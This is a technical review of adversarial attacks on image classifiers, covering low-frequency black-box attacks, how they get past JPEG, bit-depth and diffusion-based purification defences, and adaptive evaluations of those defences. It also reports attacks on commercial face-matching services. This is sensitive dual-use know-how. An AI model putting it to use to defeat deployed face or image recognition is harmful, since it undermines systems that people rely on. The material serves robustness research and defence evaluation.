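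Li and colleagues calculate that 100 probes in the full space give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02. For a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, they report that ρ, the fraction of the gradient's norm that the subspace captures, can reach 0.5 and that the cosine rises to around 0.06. That cosine is too high, since their formula gives at most 0.052 for these values. For a realistic c_m it gives about 0.04, which is double the full-space cosine.

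The value of ρ implies a captured share of 25 per cent at r = 1/4, four times what a random subspace of that size would capture. The subspace at r = 1/8 lies inside the one at r = 1/4 and can't capture more of the same normal, so 25 per cent is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 40 per cent at r = 1/8. The two figures come from different settings, though. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 and gave a single value without tying it to a particular type of subspace. Still, their figure fits the lower estimate of 14 per cent better.

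They tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. The first contains all bilinear enlargements of a 56 × 56 grid, and the second is the DCT subspace at r = 1/4. For the third, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which gradients from five other networks, including a ResNet-50 and a VGG16, varied most.

The table shows the share of 50 ImageNet images on which each attack reached the given MSE. An MSE of 0.0001 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 3.9.

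| MSE limit | Queries | HSJA, full space | Bilinear | DCT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces beat the full space by a wide margin, but 50 images are too few to rank the three. They still lead at 20,000 queries, even under the tighter limit. This fits the formula, by which the full space catches up with r = 1/4 at about 59,000 probes for a share of 25 per cent. Every attack did better on a ResNet-18 that recognises 100 faces. Within 5,000 queries, the full-space attack reached an MSE of 0.0001 on 76 per cent of images, and the subspace attacks reached it on 90 to 96 per cent.

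Li and colleagues also tested two commercial face services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, with one pair of pictures for each. On Face++, the attack sought a picture of a woman that the service would match to a certain man. After more than 6,000 queries, the full-space result still showed two pairs of eyes. On Azure, the attack started from a picture of a cat and sought a picture of a woman's face that the service would not detect as a face. The full-space attack left cat ears behind the woman's head. The subspace attacks produced smaller and smoother changes in both cases. To deal with rounding, the attack multiplied each label by the change that remained after rounding in the uploaded file, instead of the intended probe.

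### Fixed frequency ratios and the stalling boundary attack

Guo and colleagues ran the low-frequency boundary attack with different fixed values of r. At higher r, the average MSE fell quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while at lower r it fell more slowly but ended lower. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from the formula, in which a small subspace gives fast early progress and then levels off, while a larger one starts more slowly and finishes ahead.

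The boundary attack doesn't average probes, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, and the fixed step size may explain the stalling. Suppose δ is a fraction of the current distance to the original picture, and let a be the cosine between the current perturbation and the normal n. Adding noise in a unit direction v and scaling back to the old length changes the cosine to about (a + δ⟨v, n⟩)/√(1 + δ²). The label stays wrong only if the cosine doesn't fall, which requires

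⟨v, n⟩ ≥ a(√(1 + δ²) − 1)/δ ≈ aδ/2.

With δ = 0.2, the noise must have a component of at least 0.1a along the normal, even before the attack moves the picture towards the original. This component is typically only about ‖P_S n‖/√m in size. As the perturbation improves, a grows and the requirement gets harder to meet.

If the attack stalls when fewer than one draw in a thousand succeeds, the cosine a can't rise much above 31‖P_S n‖/√m. For the full space this limit is 0.08, which leaves the perturbation more than twelve times as long as the margin. The limit is 0.16 at r = 1/4 with a captured share of 25 per cent, and 0.40 at r = 1/8 with a captured share of 40 per cent. At r = 1/16 the step size no longer matters, because the captured share already limits the cosine to 0.41. With a fixed step size, the attack therefore stalls earlier in larger subspaces. This suggests that the low-frequency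 version could drop its second query only because its subspaces were small.

The flat model doesn't explain why high ratios did better at first. Averaging may be part of the reason, because an average MSE depends mostly on the images with the longest perturbations. If a few images have very little of their normal in a small subspace, their slow progress would dominate the early part of the curve. The boundary may also curve more far from the original image, where the attack begins.

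The upper limit on accuracy may not hold strictly for this attack either. If the starting noise covers all frequencies, the perturbation begins outside the subspace, and only the later steps lie within it. Each successful step shrinks the starting noise, but some of it remains in the final perturbation.

A single fixed r was a poor choice for the boundary attack. In the Hyperband version, the perturbation shrank quickly at first and kept shrinking.

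### GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA

Attacks with quite different search methods use the same subspace. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reviews seven label-only methods, including QEBA, GeoDA and SurFree.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) treats the boundary near the image as flat. Like QEBA, it estimates the normal by adding Gaussian probes to a boundary point and reversing the sign of those that leave the label correct. It then searches from the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes, which gives a new and closer boundary point. On a flat boundary, the distance to this point is the margin divided by the cosine of the angle between the latest estimate and the true normal. The last rounds therefore need the most accurate estimates, so the attack increases the number of queries geometrically from round to round.

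GeoDA describes prior knowledge through the covariance matrix of the probes. To search only low frequencies, the attacker uses

Σ = (1/m) Σ_i s_i s_iᵀ,

where s_1 to s_m are the low-frequency DCT waves. If the attacker has a substitute model and its normal g, the choice Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ makes probes along g more common while still covering every direction, and β sets how far the attacker trusts the substitute.

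Rahmati and colleagues prove that the average of N probes differs from its expected value by at most about √(Tr R / N), plus a smaller term, where R is the covariance of the sign-corrected probes. The low-frequency Σ above has a total variance of 1 for any m, so this error is about 1/√N. The expected value has length √(2/(πm)), which grows as m shrinks, and the ratio of this length to the error is √(cN/m), the same quantity as in the cosine formula. Probes with a covariance matrix of rank m can recover only the part of the normal inside the subspace. Rahmati and colleagues note that a full-rank matrix is enough to recover all of it, and the mixture with g has full rank whenever β is above zero.

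*SurFree* uses no queries to estimate the boundary's normal. In each round, it draws a random direction v and searches the plane that contains v, the original image and the current boundary point. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on that line closest to the original lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current boundary point, so the attack only has to find the right angle along this circle. It tries large angles on both sides, then smaller ones, and refines the first success with a binary search. If no angle works, it drops the direction. Each new direction is orthogonal to the most recent ones, which avoids repeating earlier searches.

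On a flat boundary, each direction v that SurFree tries raises the squared cosine between the perturbation and the normal by ⟨v, n⟩², which averages ‖P_S n‖²/m. A label probe raises it by about 64 per cent as much but takes only one query, while SurFree usually needs several per direction, so in this model SurFree gains less per query than a normal estimate that wastes no queries. Its advantage at small budgets, from a few hundred to a thousand queries, probably comes from using each gain immediately. The other attacks use a block of queries on probes before shortening the perturbation, and with a few hundred queries they complete only a few blocks.

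SurFree builds its directions by setting low-frequency DCT coefficients to −1, 0 or 1 at random. In the paper's experiments, the attack worked better with the DCT applied to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels than to the whole image. Block directions aren't strictly low-frequency across the whole image, so this result suggests that the attack benefits from local changes as well as smooth ones.

*CGBA* (2023) uses a semicircular search in the plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and the estimated normal. *GSBA^K* later adapted this search to scores. *CGBA* found that untargeted attacks meet boundaries with low curvature, while targeted attacks meet strongly curved boundaries around a narrow region of the target class. CGBA-H, a variant designed for high curvature, did better on targeted attacks and worse on untargeted ones.

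The paper also varied the size of the DCT subspace. For untargeted attacks, SurFree did best at a reduction factor of 2 (r = 1/2). In the flat model, SurFree should benefit from a smaller subspace as long as the captured share falls more slowly than the number of dimensions. The white-box figures suggest that this holds down to r = 1/16, so the result at r = 1/2 suggests either that the captured share is smaller than those figures imply or that SurFree's angle search has a limit. CGBA produced much shorter untargeted perturbations than SurFree at every reduction factor. In targeted attacks, CGBA-H and AHA performed about equally with few queries, and CGBA-H pulled ahead with more.

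### Hard-label attacks since 2025

Inaccurate normal estimates remain a problem even with better search geometry. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) tried to use the normal more precisely by estimating it a second time, inside the two-dimensional search plane, with 100 extra probes. The first estimate, made in the DCT subspace with a reduction factor of 4, was far from the second. The paper attributes the gap to using far fewer queries than there are dimensions. This agrees with the cosine formula, which predicts that an estimate from 100 probes at r = 1/4 would have a cosine of only 0.04 with the true normal. The attack kept CGBA's low-frequency estimator because it still shortens the perturbation efficiently.

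*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* uses frequencies only to choose the starting direction. Its attack, DPAttack, searches over sign patterns, in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. Earlier attacks of this type start with every value moving up, and other label-only attacks start from random noise or a picture of another class. DPAttack takes the DCT of the clean image in blocks and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws noise with the same variances and keeps only the signs. This requires no queries.

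On a ResNet-50, the model mislabelled the picture at these average distances along each starting direction:

| Starting direction | Average ℓ2 distance | Average ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 0.363 |
| Picture of another class | 55.2 | 0.362 |
| All values up (as in ADBA) | 114.9 | 0.354 |
| Block-DCT noise with the image's own variances | 28.9 | 0.078 |

The ℓ∞ distance shrinks by a factor of more than four. Part of that gain comes from taking signs, which maximizes the ℓ2 length for a given ℓ∞ size. The ℓ2 column, which shows an improvement by a factor of 1.7 over Gaussian noise, is therefore the better measure of the direction itself.

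The paper justifies its choice by measuring how strongly the loss responds to noise at each block frequency, for 1,000 ImageNet images. The response generally falls from low to high frequencies. In a vision transformer, it closely follows the natural variation of clean images, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.93 for the three colour channels. On ResNet-50, the correlations are above 0.9 for the two colour-difference channels but only 0.03 for brightness, so the frequency content of photographs is an unreliable guide to which brightness changes affect this network.

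Tuning the noise to one network's most sensitive frequencies helped only slightly against that network and did much worse against others. This favours a fixed rule for choosing frequencies when the attacker doesn't know the target network.

### Subspaces learned from a reference model

An attacker could also derive a subspace from data. If networks share sensitive directions, the attacker could find them on a model with known weights and search only those directions on the target.

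Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, compute gradients on a reference network, DenseNet-121, usually for 9,000 images. They use an explanation method such as GradCAM to find the parts of each image that matter most to the network's decision, and pick out the corresponding parts of the gradient. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on both the full gradients and the selected parts. During the attack, they feed random vectors into the decoder half and use its outputs as the random directions of an existing attack.

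The table gives median ℓ2 distances for HSJA with and without the learned directions, using GradCAM and 100 test images per row.

| Target model | Untargeted, full space | Untargeted, learned | Targeted, full space | Targeted, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 | 4.14 | 2.78 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 | 9.14 | 3.64 |
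| ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 | 2.51 | 9.62 | 6.63 |

Liu and colleagues ran each attack with enough queries to approach convergence, but the full-space attack still stopped short of the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. Restricting the directions can't shorten that distance, so the gap between the restricted and full-space attacks measures how efficiently they search. On the bird classifier, the learned version of HSJA lowered the model's accuracy to 66 per cent (at an ℓ2 limit of 2) in under 1,000 queries, while ordinary HSJA needed about 10,000.

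The paper offers a proof that adversarial perturbations have low rank. To first order, the shortest perturbation for an image is a combination of the gradients of the class outputs, so it lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. But this subspace is different for every image, and finding it requires the target's gradients. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a single subspace that works for many images, which a black-box attacker needs.

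In a separate test, Liu and colleagues treated each perturbation as a matrix of pixels and kept only the largest 20 per cent of its singular values. The attacks reconstructed from these values had a median length of 2.44, close to the 2.27 of the originals. A low-rank perturbation is not necessarily low-frequency, since a pattern of one-pixel stripes has rank one but contains the highest frequency along one axis.

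It remains unclear whether learned directions work better than fixed low-frequency ones. Liu and colleagues compare their attack with the full space and with PCA but not with a DCT subspace. Li and colleagues found no advantage for PCA directions over the DCT, and suggest that 280,000 examples may have been too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions. The results for PCA also conflict. It clearly helped in QEBA, but in the 2026 experiments it performed about as badly as no restriction. The amount of data could explain this difference. The later test used 9,000 images and kept 9,024 components. If each image yields one gradient vector, the vectors span at most 9,000 dimensions, so PCA would have kept every direction in the sample, including noise.

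The autoencoder did much better than PCA on the same data, but it may have learned something close to a low-frequency rule. Its encoder halves the image's width and height four times, to a 14 × 14 grid, and the decoder enlarges that grid again. This structure may itself favour smooth patterns.

Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, ordinary HSJA reached a median distance of 1.81. Directions learned from ImageNet photographs reduced it to 0.58, and directions learned from photographs of faces to 0.75 (both with LIME, another explanation method). Faces and birds share few specific features, so most of the gain probably comes from properties common to gradients on all natural photographs, such as smoothness. Running HSJA with DCT noise at r = 1/8 on the same images would show how much the learned directions add.

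## Why denoising and compression let low-frequency changes through

An online service may alter an uploaded picture before its network classifies it, to save space or to remove a possible attack. Such an input-transformation defence must keep enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise it. In a photograph, much of that content is low-frequency, so a low-frequency perturbation lies among the components the defence has to keep.

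### What the common transformations remove

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* and *Shield* proposed JPEG as a defence. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) also covered cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, total variation minimisation and image quilting. Its settings of JPEG quality 75 and a bit depth of 3 became standard, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still uses both as baselines.

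Smoothing with a 3 × 3 mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. This cuts the L2 norm of independent pixel noise to a third, but the fastest axis-aligned wave in the low-frequency subspace at r = 1/8, which has a period of 16.6 pixels, keeps 95 per cent of its amplitude.

Cropping and rescaling disrupt a perturbation by moving it relative to the network's filters. After a one-pixel shift, pixel noise is uncorrelated with its unshifted copy, but a wave with a 16.6-pixel wavelength still has a correlation of 93 per cent.

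Total variation minimisation looks for an image close to the input in which neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. If total variation is the sum of absolute differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels, a low-frequency wave can have about 15 per cent of the total variation of pixel noise with equal L2 norm, so removing the wave reduces total variation much less. Image quilting, another defence, rebuilds the picture from patches in a database.

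*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes total variation minimisation and quilting as effective when the network trains on transformed images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), another survey, covers all of these except cropping and rescaling, and concludes that the ones it covers don't withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind.

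### A JPEG example at quality 75

A JPEG encoder converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels and cuts each into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It takes the DCT of every block, divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same step, so every coefficient ends up at the nearest multiple of its step. The steps in the standard brightness table run from 10 to 121. At quality 75, common software halves them, which gives 8 for the block's average, 6 for its three nearest neighbours in the table and up to 61 at high frequencies.

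A grey perturbation with an MSE of 0.001 on a 224 × 224 image changes a typical pixel by about 8 steps on the 255-step scale, so its length within an 8 × 8 block is about 64.5. The block DCT preserves this length, and the perturbation's frequency affects only how the length is divided among the block's 64 coefficients.

Pixel noise spreads its squared length evenly across a block's DCT coefficients, changing each by about 8. At r = 1/8, the fastest wave along an axis makes just under half a cycle in 8 pixels, so low-frequency noise of the same length puts about 96 per cent of its squared length into the lowest four coefficients. Each of the four would change by about 32 if they shared it equally, but the one for the block's average changes the most.

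| Block coefficient (row, column) | Rounding step | Typical shift, noise at r = 1/8 | Typical shift, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average | 8 | 51 | 8 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 6 | 25 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 15 | under 1 | 8 |
| (6, 5), the largest step | 61 | under 1 | 8 |

The low-frequency shifts are two to six times the rounding steps, so rounding barely affects them. Most high-frequency coefficients of a photograph are close to zero, and rounding sets anything below half a step to zero. With a step of 61, pixel noise exceeds half a step in fewer than 2 of 10,000 cases.

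JPEG at this quality is still a weak filter. In a block where the photograph is flat, about 55 per cent of the pixel noise survives, measured along the direction of the original noise, because the quantisation steps for low frequencies are small. If the noise is independent in the three colour channels, its brightness component is a third smaller, and about 39 per cent of that component survives. The encoder usually stores the colour-difference channels at half resolution and with coarser steps, which removes nearly all of the pixel noise there. The low-frequency waves with the highest frequencies lose some of their colour in the same way.

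### The boundary attack against JPEG and 3-bit depth

Guo and colleagues expected low-frequency attacks to get past these defences because denoising usually leaves low frequencies alone. They ran both versions of the boundary attack on a ResNet-50 defended either by JPEG compression at quality 75 or by bit-depth reduction to 3 bits. They averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images, using only images that the network still classified correctly after the transformation.

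The ordinary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency attack reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries against both defences, without using any knowledge of them. The defences still slowed it, since on the undefended network it reached about a third of that MSE in fewer than 3,000 queries.

Guo and colleagues plot averages and don't give a success rate for the defended networks. An average MSE near 0.001 implies that some images stayed above that limit, and both attacks failed on one of their sample images.

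### A boundary that has moved, or one that is hard to find

A defence can stop a black-box attack by moving the decision boundary farther from the picture, so that every successful perturbation has to be larger. It can also leave the boundary close but make the model's response flat or stepped. Small changes to the input then leave the processed picture unchanged, or change it in ways unrelated to the attacker's step, so the search can't tell which direction to move in.

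The low-frequency result helps to separate these causes, because a successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin. An average MSE of 0.001 corresponds to a root-mean-square perturbation length of 12.27, so the defended network's boundary lies within that distance on average. The ordinary attack made no progress even though it can search every direction, including the low-frequency ones, so its failure came at least partly from the search. The boundary may also have moved outwards, since the white-box attack on an undefended ResNet-50 needed a length of only 2.05.

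Filtering also can't explain the result for bit-depth reduction. Reducing to 3 bits rounds every colour value to one of eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the 255-step scale. It rounds each value separately and doesn't selectively remove any frequency range.

Rounding can also hide the boundary from small random steps by adding noise to them. Suppose a value lies at a random position between two rounding thresholds a distance q apart, and the attacker changes it by s, where |s| < q. The rounded value jumps by q with probability |s|/q and otherwise stays the same. The average change is still s, but the average squared change is q|s| instead of s², and the excess is noise from the rounding.

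At an MSE of 0.001, a noise step with δ = 0.2 changes a typical colour value by 1.6 on the 255-step scale. The table shows the ratio of the rounding noise's length to this step's length, assuming grey perturbations and values spread evenly between thresholds.

| Defence | Step in random pixel directions | Step at r = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 3-bit depth | 4.1 | 4.1 |

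With JPEG, the low-frequency step survives mostly intact because it changes the coefficients that have the smallest rounding steps. Bit-depth reduction adds the same amount of noise to both kinds of step, but the low-frequency step moves the picture further towards the boundary. The rounding noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions, so its component along the boundary normal is about four times that of a random pixel step. The component of a low-frequency step is 5 times that of a pixel step if the captured share is 40 per cent, and 3 times if it is 14 per cent. The intended change is then about as strong as the rounding noise, so the label again depends on the step enough to be informative.

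Step size may matter as much as frequency. The ordinary boundary attack shrinks δ when too many steps fail, and a step a quarter as long picks up about twice as much rounding noise relative to its length. The attack could therefore shrink its steps until changes in the label come almost entirely from rounding. The low-frequency version avoided this by keeping δ fixed at 0.2. Guo and colleagues changed the directions and the step rule together, so their test can't separate the two effects.

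An attacker with access to the network can avoid the stepped response with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth function, often the identity, to compute the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works well against mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG because their output stays close to their input. Diffusion models change the image much more, so this approximation is much less effective against them.

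### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses one to clean the input. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture,

x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε,

and then runs the model's denoising steps back to a clean picture, which goes to an ordinary classifier. The time t* at which the noising stops sets the amount of noise. The idea is that the added noise drowns the perturbation and the model rebuilds a natural image.

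More of a perturbation survives at frequencies where the photograph itself is strong. The best linear denoiser multiplies each frequency by S/(S + N), where S and N are the typical squared coefficients of the photograph and the noise at that frequency. Suppose the photograph's values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 95 per cent of their variance lies in the low-frequency subspace at r = 1/8. With the usual noise schedule and t* = 0.15, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.26 relative to the picture, on the same scale. The denoiser then keeps 98 per cent of each low-frequency coefficient and about 5 per cent of each high-frequency one, including whatever the attacker added. A diffusion model is not linear, but it can also rely more on the low frequencies of its input, because the photograph is stronger than the noise there.

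Adding more noise does little to solve this. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three values of t*, under an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The table adds the noise level and the share kept by the linear denoiser, calculated under the assumptions above.

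| t* | Noise, standard deviation | Low-frequency share kept | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 97% | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 91% | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 79% | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Raising t* from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the defence's clean accuracy by about 12 points, yet the linear denoiser would still keep nearly four-fifths of a low-frequency perturbation. *NADD* (2026) describes the same limit, where too much noise removes a picture's global content and increases misclassification.

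A low-frequency perturbation can still fail against a purifier. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) altered the amplitudes, phases and pixel values of ImageNet images to fool three networks. The changes were mostly high-frequency on ResNet-50, but mostly at middle and low frequencies on the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. Purification at t* = 0.15 restored much of the accuracy on all three networks, and helped the transformers more than ResNet-50.

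The attack in this test apparently targeted the undefended networks and kept each perturbation as small as possible. The resulting images lie just across the decision boundary, so the random changes from purification can be enough to move them back. An attacker who expects purification can push the image farther past the boundary or choose a perturbation direction that purification doesn't remove.

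### Purifiers that protect the low frequencies

Some newer purifiers deliberately preserve the low frequencies of the picture they receive. Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked images and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase grows roughly steadily with frequency. At every denoising step, their purifier, FreqPure, therefore copies the low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked picture into the current estimate and keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range of the attacked picture's.

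The method outperformed earlier purifiers in its tests. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it kept 59.77 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.24 per cent for DiffPure at its best noise level under the same ℓ∞ attack.

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the noise as well. It divides the attacked picture's spectrum into bands and gives larger weights to bands with lower average magnitude, which in photographs are mostly high-frequency. It then turns the weights into a map of how much noise to add at each pixel, and uses FreqPure's rules during denoising. On ImageNet, with the image–text network CLIP as the classifier, it kept 68.9 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Clean accuracy was 73.1 per cent.

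Both designs are based on measurements of attacks that could use high frequencies. If an attacker changed only low-frequency amplitudes, FreqPure would copy those changes back into the picture at every step. The main tests of both defences use attacks with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 in Huang and colleagues' ImageNet test is about a twenty-fifth of the length that Guo and colleagues allow. Pei and colleagues also warn that accurate gradients through their defence and earlier ones remain difficult to compute, which makes all of them hard to evaluate.

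### What adaptive evaluations found

Early tests overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. A purifier runs its network many times, so storing everything needed for an exact gradient takes too much memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most defence papers therefore treated BPDA, which needs no gradient of the defence, as the strongest available attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures to high memory use, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps.

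Later papers recomputed parts of the purification process during the backward pass to get full gradients. Using this method, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide denoising, did worse than their original papers claimed. *ADBM* (2024) also judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient.

Randomness also inflated the results. The purifier draws new noise on each run, so the same picture can get different labels, and an attacker may submit it repeatedly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single run underestimates this risk.

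Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected the gradient errors they found in earlier code and tested ten purifications at every attack step. Such details greatly affect the accuracy measured for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, even with the same type of classifier and the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Pei and colleagues list 66.06 per cent under AutoAttack and 51.13 per cent under projected gradient descent, an iterative white-box attack. Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19 per cent, counting a picture as fooled if any of the ten purifications gives a wrong label.

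They then strengthened the defence by letting several purified copies vote on the label, and DiffPure kept 39.45 per cent accuracy in the same setting. Kassis and colleagues argue that the purifier's noise can mask ordinary attacks because these change single pixels sharply relative to their neighbours, while smooth changes affect most of the purifier's random runs.

The low-frequency attack passes the picture through a chain of smoothing filters, each with its own weights at every pixel. It optimises these weights together with a direct change to the picture, using gradients through the whole purifier. To limit visibility, it keeps the LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures to at most 0.05, instead of bounding an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. LPIPS compares two pictures using the internal features of a neural network.

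| Purifier | Classifier and dataset | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| DiffPure | DeiT-S, ImageNet | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| GDMP | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 16.80% | 0.39% |
| GDMP | DeiT-S, ImageNet | 32.83% | 0.39% |

These accuracies were measured under majority vote on 256 images per dataset. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the defence took a vote among 128 copies against the low-frequency attack but only 10 against the ℓ∞ attack, so the low-frequency attack succeeded against a harder defence.

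The table doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the two attacks have different limits and the low-frequency one may make changes with a larger ℓ2 norm. As a partial check, Kassis and colleagues tried StAdv, an older attack that is also limited by perceptibility instead of a norm, and found that it couldn't defeat the voting defence without visible changes. Running the same attack with and without the smoothing filters, under the same ℓ2 limit, would be a more direct test. The filters favour smooth changes but don't confine them to a DCT subspace, so the result also doesn't show how few dimensions such an attack needs.

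Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, independently tested the attack from *DiffBreak* on other purifiers. It reduced a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two purifiers held up much better. AAOpt kept 85.4 per cent, and the newer TARO-2-AA kept 90.1 per cent. Both repeatedly adjust the picture to make it more natural according to a diffusion model, instead of running the diffusion process once, and both use a learned model of what adversarial changes look like. TARO-2-AA also combines the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels.

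The test used only 64 images in each of three trials, and Wesego and Rooshenas developed both surviving defences themselves. Gradients are also a concern, because an attacker has to differentiate through every adjustment the purifier makes. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that skipping the higher-order terms can make a defence look much more robust than it is. They also checked whether a point in their method where gradients stop flowing was obstructing the attack. Removing it lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but they ran this check with an ℓ∞ attack.

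Attacks that leave out some gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported accuracy under attack of 92.67 per cent on CIFAR-10 with one classifier. When Kassis and colleagues computed the missing second-order gradients, the accuracy fell to 25.78 per cent under majority vote.

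These tests are also small because they take so much computation. In one experiment on a diffusion purifier, *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a rate of 16 attacked images per day on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The purifier's randomness hampers attackers who see only labels, because it can change the label of an image near the decision boundary from one query to the next. The low-frequency attack in *DiffBreak* and *TARO* relied on gradients through the purifier, so its success doesn't show how many queries a black-box attack would need.

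## Adversarially trained models and the test of which frequencies matter

A low-frequency attack searches fewer dimensions than an unrestricted one, and those dimensions are all smooth waves. Either difference could explain its success. Shukla and colleagues separated these explanations for an attacker who sees only the model's predicted labels, by comparing cosine waves with an equal number of random directions. A year earlier, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker ran a broader test in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, with attackers who can compute gradients and with adversarially trained networks.

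Researchers at RBC Borealis suspected that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. According to the institute's website, the search for the worst perturbation during training is only approximate and nearly always ends in high-frequency noise, so training may not protect the network against smooth changes.

### Four masks of equal size

The experiment restricts the perturbation to n² DCT coefficients per colour channel, with n = 256, 128, 64 or 32. On 299-pixel images that is 73.3, 18.3, 4.6 or 1.1 per cent of the coefficients. Four masks keep the same number of coefficients in different places. At n = 128 they work out as follows:

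| Mask | Coefficients kept | Period along the faster axis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | both indices below 128 | 4.7 pixels or longer |
| Middle | larger index between about 191 and 230 | 2.6 to 3.1 pixels |
| High | larger index above about 270 | 2.0 to 2.2 pixels |
| Random | about 29 random rows and 29 random columns | any |

The random mask is the best control for the number of dimensions. It selects each coefficient with a probability of about 18 per cent, so whichever frequencies the boundary normal contains, the mask captures on average about 18 per cent of its squared length, as would a random subspace of the same size. Sharma and colleagues averaged the results over three random draws.

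The middle mask drops as many coefficients below its band as above it. Since most coefficients have high frequencies, its waves are still fast, with a period of about three pixels. At n = 32 the band is two or three indices wide and lies near index 210. Comparing the masks can therefore show that slow waves work better than very fast ones and random mixtures, but not at what frequency in between the advantage ends.

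### The attack, the networks and the defences

The attack is the momentum iterative method, which placed first among the attacks in an adversarial competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2017. It extends a one-step attack that moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The momentum method takes several smaller steps and adds a running sum of earlier gradients to each new gradient, which helps it avoid poor local optima and transfer to other networks.

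Sharma and colleagues restrict the attack by applying the mask inside the loss and again at the end. Masking inside the loss makes the attacker follow the projected gradient P_S g.

The attacks used 1,000 images from the competition's development kit. Untargeted attacks used the competition's ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and ran for one or ten steps. Targeted attacks used a limit of 32/255 and ran for ten steps.

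The undefended network was NASNet-Large, then among the most accurate on ImageNet. The defended one was an Inception-ResNet-v2 that had trained on one-step perturbations, including some computed on other networks. All four top defences in the competition used this network and put a preprocessor in front of it:

- D1, the winner, ran a trained denoiser.
- D2 resized the image and padded its edges at random.
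- D3 sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it.
- D4 applied median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

In the white-box setting, the attacker computes the perturbation on the target. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has the adversarially trained network but doesn't know about the preprocessor. In the transfer setting, the attacker computes the perturbation on other networks. The organisers planned a black-box competition, but so few groups could afford to train ImageNet models that attackers could guess which networks the defenders used. The competitors therefore faced a setting close to the grey-box one.

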